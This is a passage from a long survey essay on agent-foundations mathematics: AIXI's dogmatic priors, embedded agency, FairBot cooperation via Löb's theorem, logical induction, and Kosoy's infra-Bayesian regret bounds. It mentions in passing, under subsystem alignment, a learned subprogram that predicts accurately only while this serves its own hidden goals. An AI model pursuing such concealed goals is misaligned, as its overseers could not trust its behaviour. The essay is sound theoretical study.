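The most damaging results came from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They chose a universal machine that gives a very short program, and hence a very large weight, to a world with a trap in it. In this world everything goes normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, such as always doing nothing. If it ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on. An AIXI built on this machine will always follow that policy because it considers the risk of deviating too great, so it never finds out that the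 trap isn't there.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI stick to any given computable policy, as long as the rewards AIXI expects from that policy don't fall too close to zero. The thesis also describes an "indifference prior" for an agent that considers only a fixed number of steps. Every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. The agent considers all the scramblings equally likely, so it expects the same reward from every action, and its choice depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This particular prior doesn't have that effect on an agent that looks further ahead.

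The same construction undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal machine under which the policy scores close to the maximum. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. So the measure does not define a single quantity until someone chooses a machine, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

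The bad priors are contrived, and nobody would write one by accident. But people wanted a theory of ideal agents partly so that they would not have to rely on a designer's good sense, and the advice to "use a reasonable programming language" still relies on it. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. Under Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Exploring helps an agent that wrongly fears a trap, but it can destroy the agent if the trap is real. Researchers who start from learning theory have since tried to deal with this problem more carefully.

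### Agents inside their worlds

Another defect of AIXI, which no choice of universal machine can repair, is that it stands outside its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards back, but nothing in the environment can disrupt its calculations. All its hypotheses are computable worlds, and since AIXI itself is not computable, none of them contains AIXI. In the standard example, an AIXI controlling a robot cannot represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own computer would end its calculations.

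People had made such complaints informally for years. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the failures occur. They concentrated on a version of AIXI that treats its own past actions, along with its observations, as data to predict. This approach does not work by itself, which is useful to know because it is the obvious way to treat the agent as part of the world.

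An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Every real agent is embedded, including people. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), sorts the difficulties this causes into four problems.

For an agent that is part of the world, the problem of decision theory is how it should compare its options. Suppose a program that knows its own source code has to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. To compare them, it should work out what would happen if it took each one. But the program is deterministic, so it will take only one of them, and it isn't clear what it would mean for it to take the other.

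The problem of embedded world models is that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world bigger than itself, so the truth will not be among its hypotheses. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that it is, and learning can fail when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are 12 ahead, the agent is more than 99% sure that the coin favours heads. Eventually tails will be 12 ahead, and later heads will be again, so the agent will keep switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

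Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or improving oneself, while keeping the original goal. A program that writes a better version of itself has to trust decisions it can't foresee, because if it could predict all of the new version's decisions, it wouldn't need a new version. People who build a machine smarter than themselves are in the same position.

Subsystem alignment concerns whether an agent's own parts share its goals. An agent might search through many programs for one that predicts the weather, and find one that predicts accurately because accurate forecasts serve the program's own goals for now. Soares's story about evolution and birth control illustrates the same problem, with humans as the part that pursues its own goals.

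The division helps sort questions, but it is not a theory. The two best-known results in this area each answer a narrower, precisely stated question.

### Programs that read each other's source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you gain a point by defecting, so classical game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

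In another version of the game, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that a program could cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate, and no opponent can exploit either of them. But the arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy or rewriting it in another language makes both defect.

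*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which a group of mathematicians worked on at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof has to use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can encode statements about programs and proofs.

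Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. This is hard to predict, because each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both will search in vain and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to work out the outcome, including himself, got it wrong at first.

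Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ". For any sentence φ,

$$\text{if}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \quad\text{then}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi,$$

where the sign ⊢ means "proves". This is stranger than it looks. It is tempting to assert that if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, then the Riemann hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove that assertion, then by Löb's theorem it could prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. So PA can't vouch for its own proofs, except about things it can already prove.

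The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves □ψ, the statement that PA proves ψ, because checking a proof is only calculation. Together, ψ and □ψ give a proof of φ. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. We assumed that PA also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ, which is what ψ states. PA therefore proves ψ, and hence □ψ, and φ follows.

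To apply this to FairBot, let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, FairBot's search will eventually find the proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes φ true. PA proves this implication, written □φ → φ, from FairBot's source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so nobody can exploit it as long as PA proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this kind of argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If you replaced your FairBot with a program that defects, the other FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and defect too, so you would get 1 point instead of 2.

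The example also matters for decision theory. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their choices at the same moment. Neither choice has a causal effect on the other, so someone who looks only at causes would advise each program to defect instead and collect 3 points. But it is logically impossible for any program to get 3 points against FairBot. An agent with readable source code can't treat its choice as independent of others' predictions of it.

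Löb's theorem can also make an agent fail. In the example of the two banknotes, suppose the program searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If it finds a proof it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the sentence has a proof, then, the program will take the five. That makes the first half of the sentence true, and the second half is true because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in logic. PA can verify all this, so by Löb's theorem the sentence has a proof, and the program takes the five. The program fails because it treats "if I take the ten" as an ordinary logical conditional, even though the sentence it proved is true. Nobody has found a replacement for this conditional that everyone accepts.

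Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to delegation. A program might have to decide whether to hand over control to a successor that acts only when it has proved the action safe. To approve this in general, the program would need to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same axioms, the theorem implies that the program can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself.

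### How long a proof does cooperation take?

FairBot as I have described it may search for ever, so Critch gave it a limit of k characters, after which it gives up and defects. Löb's original theorem does not cover this case, because each step of the argument makes the proof longer, and the finished proof might not fit within the limit.

Critch therefore proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ with a subscript for "has a proof of at most this many characters". If the function f grows fast enough, then

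$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\; p(k)$$

for some threshold k̂. If p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", it follows that they cooperate once k is large enough. This works because writing down a number takes far less space than the number itself. In binary, 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits, so an argument that mentions k a few times can fit easily into k characters. Critch's result also covers two different programs with different limits, so long as each reliably cooperates when it finds the right kind of proof.

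The published proof had a gap that no one noticed for years. Levine reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems for him. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Since then, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove a version of the theorem and to prove that bounded FairBots cooperate.

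The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines, which gives some idea of how much the original argument left out. About 96,000 of those lines are for one step, showing that a proof system can verify its own proofs without an excessive increase in length. Earlier work had assumed without proof that the length grows in proportion. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only applies it to proofs that are tiny compared with k. AI agents wrote most of the code, but this hardly affects how far one should trust the result, because Lean checks it regardless of who wrote it. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

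The formal approach has also settled some questions that people had got wrong or left open. One was what happens when the bounded FairBot plays CupodBot, a more trusting counterpart that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also refuted a published example about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and two co-authors had claimed in 2022 that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but an argument very like FairBot's shows that it defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough.

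The formalisation decides 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine remain open because they depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof that a search will fail has to be. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. FairBot should cooperate in return, but it must first prove, within its own length limit, that a search with the same limit will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits. That depends on whether a system can prove in about n symbols that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction.

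Nobody has calculated the threshold k̂ for two FairBots either. The proof shows that a threshold exists but not how large it is, and finding it by experiment would take far too long because it would require searching through all proofs up to a useful length. Levine lists this as his first open problem for mathematicians. He wants to know how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can require, given a k-symbol proof of its hypothesis. He writes that a good bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

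Proof may not be the best route to cooperation. A program can instead run its opponent's code and respond to the result. Each program must sometimes act without simulating the other, or the simulations would never end. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than proof, and Levine notes that they also find it less mind-bending. Both kinds of program are only a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a great deal of work to get from them to neural networks.

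### Logical induction

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but most reasoning involves degrees of confidence. A mathematician may be fairly confident of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and someone reading an unfamiliar program usually has a good idea of what it will do without a proof. Classical probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, which was one of MIRI's complaints about the existing tools in 2015. The theory's perfect reasoner would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of π is a 7, while a sensible person who hasn't calculated it would say 10%.

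In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for this sort of belief. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it by analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every sentence each day, and a price of 50 cents means that it considers the sentence 50% likely to be true. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing theorems. Traders can buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and each trader is a program that chooses its trades in polynomial time, meaning reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

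Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader pays out one dollar and keeps 20 cents. If the reasoner repeats this mistake every day, the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must therefore come to add up to a dollar. Similarly, if the reasoner kept charging 5 cents for claims that a distant digit of π has a particular value, a trader could get rich by buying them all, since about one in ten pays out.

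Many properties follow from this one condition. In the limit, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If some quick method generates an endless list of theorems, the reasoner learns to price them near one dollar as they come up, long before the slow process proves them. Given enough computing time, it also learns patterns in data. It can even price sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". Any definite answer would refute itself, but as the reasoner meets a new sentence of this kind each day, its prices settle close to 50 cents.

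Logical inductors also come to trust their own future beliefs. Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving that all its proofs are sound, but trust that comes in degrees can avoid part of this problem. This makes logical induction relevant to delegation as well as belief.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm. Each day it takes a longer initial stretch of the list of all possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one trader. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a significant profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A theorem from topology guarantees that such prices exist, provided traders adjust their bets smoothly as prices change. The algorithm approximates them by brute-force search.

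Nobody could use this algorithm in practice. The list of traders includes every fast program, the search grows hopelessly large within a few days, and the guarantees concern only the long run. You could replace a logical inductor's first billion prices with nonsense and it would still meet the definition, because traders could make only a finite profit from them. *Logical Induction* describes its result as a first step, to be compared with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run, rather than with efficient algorithms. By that standard it did well, since it turned a vague complaint about probability theory into a condition that a program can satisfy.

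The theory covers belief but not choice. An agent could use the prices to estimate how much it would get by taking the ten-dollar note. But if it never takes the note, bets about what would happen if it did are never settled, so a trader can keep the estimate at zero without losing money. AIXI with a dogmatic prior likewise avoids an action because of a mistaken belief that only taking the action could correct. The usual fix for both is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random, which is unattractive when some actions can't be undone.

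### Where the four problems stand

Several of these results are proven theorems. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Programs can cooperate because of what they prove about each other. A computable process can assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The first two count as discoveries about agents in general, since they hold for any agent that fits the definitions. But they are closer to limits and possibilities than to a theory that predicts what a given agent will do.

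Much of the rest is deconfusion. The banknote example shows that a formula many people would have written down without question is wrong, and why, but it doesn't tell anyone how to build a good decision-maker. Similarly, the work on AIXI gave researchers a precise list of the things AIXI does that an embedded agent can't do in the same way. This kind of clarification is valuable, though it is hard to say how valuable until someone builds on it.

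None of the four problems has a complete formulation that the field accepts, but some are much closer than others, and world models have come furthest. Logical induction is a widely respected standard for uncertainty about logic. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a consistent way for equally powerful ideal agents to reason about one another, using an imaginary oracle that answers at random when a question would otherwise lead to paradox. The field still lacks an account of how a goal survives when the agent revises its picture of the world, as in Soares's example of an AI that wants diamond and then learns about protons.

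Researchers have made one central part of the delegation problem precise, the obstacle from Löb's theorem. They have no agreed definition of a trustworthy successor, particularly when a human who can't state their goals exactly is delegating. In decision theory, they have many exact examples and largely agree on which answers would be embarrassing, but they have no accepted account of what it would mean for a deterministic program to have acted differently.

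Subsystem alignment is the furthest behind. Stating the problem precisely would require defining when a part of a program has a goal. Levine's September 2026 survey still treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as something for mathematicians to work towards. He also points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a world model, so observing a system isn't enough to identify its goal without further assumptions. Levine lists exact questions about Löb's theorem that a mathematician could start on now, but work on subsystem alignment would have to begin by deciding what to prove.

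## Can learning theory supply a better theory of agents?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, first looks for precise criteria that would make an AI system safe if it met them, and then for algorithms that provably do. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside review of her work, calls this approach "desiderata-first". The more common approach is to start from an algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and try to make it safe.

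*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out Kosoy's programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The programme takes its standard of success from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what programs can learn and how much data they need. By this standard, an agent has learned a fact once it behaves as well as it could if it were given the fact. Kosoy hopes to use the theory as cryptographers use theirs, to prove that a design is aligned. People would then only have to check the proof's assumptions, although the proof would not guarantee that the design is safe.

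She also makes a bolder argument that alignment needs such a theory. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, she argues, an AI without it will probably be too weak to protect humanity, and an AI with it will probably be misaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are likely to miss if they overlook something important. The first claim depends on the assumption that humanity needs a powerful AI to protect it from other AIs, which people who would rather halt AI development don't accept. The second depends on the assumption that testing can't make up for gaps in understanding, which was already the disputed step in Soares's case for theory.

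### Regret

Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. Learning theorists often study it using the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. An agent that plays 100 rounds on a machine that pays 0.5 on average, when the machine beside it pays 0.6, has a regret of 10.

Every learner has some regret, because it has to try the machines to find out what they pay. A good strategy is to play whichever machine could plausibly have the highest average payout, given the results so far. If the machine really pays that much, the learner loses nothing, and otherwise it learns something. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. If regret were exactly √T, the average loss per round would fall from 0.01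 after 10,000 rounds to 0.001 after a million.

AIXI, the ideal agent from which Kosoy's agenda starts, has no such guarantee. It does best on average over all the worlds it considers possible, but we live in only one of them. Kosoy wants a bound on regret that holds in each possible world separately. She sees a hint in human history that such bounds exist. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they turned out to be able to design rockets.

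### Where the guarantees fail

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per round forever and the other to a room that gives no reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. However it chooses, there is a possible world in which its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2, and it can't use later experience to recover. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps, although the real world has many. Other people can also create traps, because they remember what an agent has done to them.

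Kosoy's proposed remedy is to give the agent some actions that its designers already know are safe. The agent may discover more safe actions by trying these, and its regret would be measured only against the best policy it could discover this way. Someone still has to supply the first safe actions, and an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could only approximately establish that new ones are safe.

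Even a world without traps can be hard to learn. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only when the agent types the right 20-bit password, and lets the agent start again after each mistake. This world is simple to describe, and the agent is never more than about 20 steps from the reward, but it will need about half a million attempts on average to find the password. So a good bound can't depend only on how much information there is to learn and how long it takes to get from one state to another.

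Ordinary guarantees also assume realisability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. An embedded agent can rarely count on this. Without it, a Bayesian's beliefs may never converge, as in the earlier fair-coin example.

Other agents make the problem worse, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may be too sophisticated to belong to H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob needs a strategy outside H to do well, which makes Alice's assumption about him false. Finding a natural set H that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open.

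The usual fallback is to assume nothing about the world and guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on a given list. This works for short lists. But Kosoy and Pathak note that in bandit problems the regret (the learner's shortfall from the best strategy) grows as the square root of the list's length, so a list of a trillion strategies would multiply it by a million. It is easy to prove that no learner can meet the guarantee for infinite lists.

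### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets an agent represent its beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent evaluates each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set for that action, then takes the action with the best such result.

Suppose a bet costs 0.45 and pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range puts the chance at 0.55, expects to gain 0.10 and accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent judges the bet by its worst case, where the chance is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.05, so it declines.

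Now suppose there is also a bet on tails at the same price. By itself it looks even worse to the agent, because the chance of tails could be as low as 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.15. But the agent will buy both bets together, since they cost 0.90 and one of them is sure to pay 1. No single probability of heads would make both bets bad separately and good together, so this agent is not just a Bayesian who is pessimistic about the coin.

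People sometimes behave this way. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet on red as much as a bet on black, but they value either bet less if the ball comes from the unknown urn. A Bayesian can't do this, because the values a Bayesian assigns to the two bets on either urn must add up to the full prize.

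A learner can handle unrealisable worlds if its hypotheses can leave some things unspecified. Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and their choice depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A conventional learner would need a hypothesis that correctly predicts all this. In Kosoy's model, a hypothesis specifies only the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on a third road. The algorithm can learn these two numbers and set the lights for the worst possible split between beach and cinema, without predicting the split. One of the learner's hypotheses must still be true, but it can be simple even if the world is very complicated.

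In general, a hypothesis h assigns to each action x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes. If r is the reward and h* is the true hypothesis, the best result that an agent could guarantee and its regret after T rounds are

$$V_{h^*}=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r],\qquad R_T = T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

This is a weaker notion of regret than usual. It compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the world will do within the limits that hypothesis sets. In the coin example, V is 0, because declining guarantees 0 and accepting guarantees only −0.05.

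The agent also needs a new way to update its beliefs. A Bayesian can forget possibilities that an observation has ruled out, but for an agent that plans for the worst case, which distribution is worst overall may depend on what would have happened in those possibilities. If the agent forgot them, it might abandon a good plan halfway through. So each item in an infra-Bayesian belief includes an extra number for the value of the possibilities now ruled out. When every set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

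### The bounds and their assumptions

Kosoy proved that regret can grow as slowly as about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a class of problems that includes the traffic lights. The bound assumes that each hypothesis imposes linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. It grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and gets worse if the constraints barely touch the edge of the set of possible probabilities.

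In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) reduced the square of the dimension to the dimension itself and proved results for a much wider range of problems. A good action should either earn nearly as much as the best one or reveal something that helps tell the hypotheses apart. They defined a quantity that measures how badly a problem can fail to offer such actions. If this quantity shrinks fast enough as the agent demands finer distinctions, and the agent can make good enough forecasts, the agent can learn the problem with regret that grows more slowly than T. If the quantity shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret below T raised to some fixed power less than 1. This comes closer to a general theory than a bound for one algorithm, because it shows which problems any agent could learn.

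Their forecasting method builds on an idea from logical induction. It runs an imaginary prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimist who profits whenever the market expects too much reward. The method sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible.

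Appel and Kosoy also covered a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between S states, with A possible actions in each, for T episodes of H steps. Regret grows as about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}.$$

With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound is roughly 0.7 per episode after a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes that the reward an agent can guarantee is at most 1 per episode, so the bound hardly constrains the agent until it has had many more than a million episodes. An actual agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

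Neither work provided an algorithm that provably runs fast. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case of Kosoy's problem. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents its guess about which outcomes can follow which actions, and chooses the action with the best worst case under that guess. This makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true, as in the slot machine strategy, and pessimistic about everything the hypothesis leaves open. When the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of T.

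The learner's running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret grows roughly as √T. But this requires both the set of possible actions and the set of possible outcomes to be balls. If the outcomes form a simplex instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. A simplex is the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so this is an ordinary case. The problem can also become NP-hard if the set of actions has flat faces or the constraints are slightly richer. In another example, learning is hard even though an agent that knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best action.

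None of these bounds deals with traps. In a bandit problem the choices are the same in every round, and in the reinforcement learning result the world resets with each episode. The results make substantial progress on worlds more complex than any hypothesis the agent considers, but irreversible actions remain about as hard for the theory as before.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

When none of an agent's hypotheses is true, another approach is to enlarge the set until it includes the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a mostly Google team that includes Hutter, describes agents whose hypotheses are each about a whole universe that contains the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it has to learn about itself too. Wyeth and Hutter had found that this kind of prediction alone is not enough to embed AIXI in its world.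 The team also gives its agents reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let equally powerful ideal agents reason about one another. These allow the agents to form hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like themselves.

An agent of this kind treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates without reading any source code. Its preference for simple universes makes it expect some similarity from the start. A program that describes two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated ones.

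The team proves that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, these agents come to predict one another consistently. They end up in what the team calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. A regret bound would be a stronger guarantee, since an agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it doing nothing could also be in such an equilibrium.

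Kosoy raised another objection to reflective oracles in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she was discussing earlier work. Many different oracles are possible, and the solution requires all the agents to use the same one, as if someone had coordinated their design. Copies of one AI system might share an oracle, but this is less plausible for systems from rival companies, or for an AI and a human.

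An infra-Bayesian agent needs no shared oracle, because its hypothesis can leave the other agent's behaviour unspecified. But if it knows nothing about how its copy will move, it will defect, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point and cooperating could earn none. It will cooperate only if its hypothesis links the copy's move to its own. Kosoy considers the ability to express such links one of infra-Bayesianism's main advantages over other ways of handling unrealisable worlds.

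Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can also take an open box containing 1 dollar. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box yields 10α dollars on average and taking both yields 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent always chose the better option, but its designers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

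Kosoy's own approach to embedding is called infra-Bayesian physicalism. AIXI favours hypotheses that are simple when written as rules for its own observations. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, but those laws would become very complicated if they had to describe the colours reaching one person's retina. Kosoy wants an agent's hypotheses to describe the world as physics does, so that the agent can also care about things it never observes. She has proposed an alignment method based on this approach, but describes the method as hypothetical.

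### What caution costs

The most obvious objection to infra-Bayesianism is that an agent that always plans for the worst will miss good opportunities. Aryal and colleagues measured the cost in a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, and the Bayesian agents did. These are the results for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest:

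| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped a lot when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. It made no difference when the prior was right and most worlds were risky, and in mostly safe worlds it made regret about a hundred times larger. This is a reasonable trade for someone who fears disaster and distrusts their priors, but the experiment can't show how often real designers are in that position.

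In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knew only that one machine paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, with the chances changing every round. It always played the second machine, whose chance of paying out was never below 40%, and would have done so however often the first one paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first machine look attractive.

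Kosoy says the imagined opponent is only a mathematical way to express aversion to risks that nobody can quantify. Appel and Kosoy give a more useful answer, which is that more than one hypothesis can be true at once, and an agent with low regret must do nearly as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the agent in the coin example also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is always between 0.55 and 0.65, and this is true. To have low regret, the agent must then gain nearly 0.10 per bet in the long run, which it can do only by accepting the bets. It is pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open, so an agent with precise and true hypotheses need not be very cautious. The agent with the two machines could never do better because it had only one hypothesis, and that hypothesis was vague. Designers must therefore still find a good set of hypotheses.

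### Trained networks and other researchers

Nobody has derived a bound of this kind for the neural networks that companies train. A comment under the review of Kosoy's work argues that the gap between the theory and these networks is smaller than it looks, because any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior. Kosoy herself thinks that transformers, the networks behind language models, may already use something like the prior her theory needs, one broad enough for the real world and practical to compute with. But researchers can't yet describe the prior or the rate of learning, so they can't use the theory to predict what a particular network will do.

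Kosoy has chosen not to prioritize closing this gap, because academics already work on the theory of deep learning and she worries that a breakthrough there would also make AI more powerful. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues doesn't close the gap. It handles only small problems in which nothing carries over between rounds except what the agent has learned, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

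The agenda also depends heavily on one person, Kosoy, who wrote or co-wrote all three works that proved the main bounds. She disagrees with Soares's view that adding researchers to an alignment programme hardly helps, and says hers has many problems people could work on in parallel. She has recorded lectures and compiled a reading list for newcomers, and an organisation called ALTER announced a prize for work on the agenda. The work that Aryal and fourteen co-authors did together in a mentoring programme is some evidence that outsiders can contribute.

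The evidence that the work accumulates is better. In 2023 Kosoy's list of open problems included extending her bandit results to reinforcement learning and finding out how much computing power the learner needs. Appel and Kosoy have since partly solved the first problem, and Kosoy and Pathak the second. AI systems have begun to help. Kosoy and Pathak had proved, mostly by themselves, that regret need not grow faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound on regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

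## Must all capable minds have something in common?

Some safety researchers assume that an agent does well and infer what kind of agent it must be, whereas a regret bound starts from an agent's design and establishes how well it will do. These researchers have argued that every capable agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility, must contain a model of its world, and will probably share many of its concepts with other minds. If these arguments work, they apply even to systems that nobody has built.

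### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

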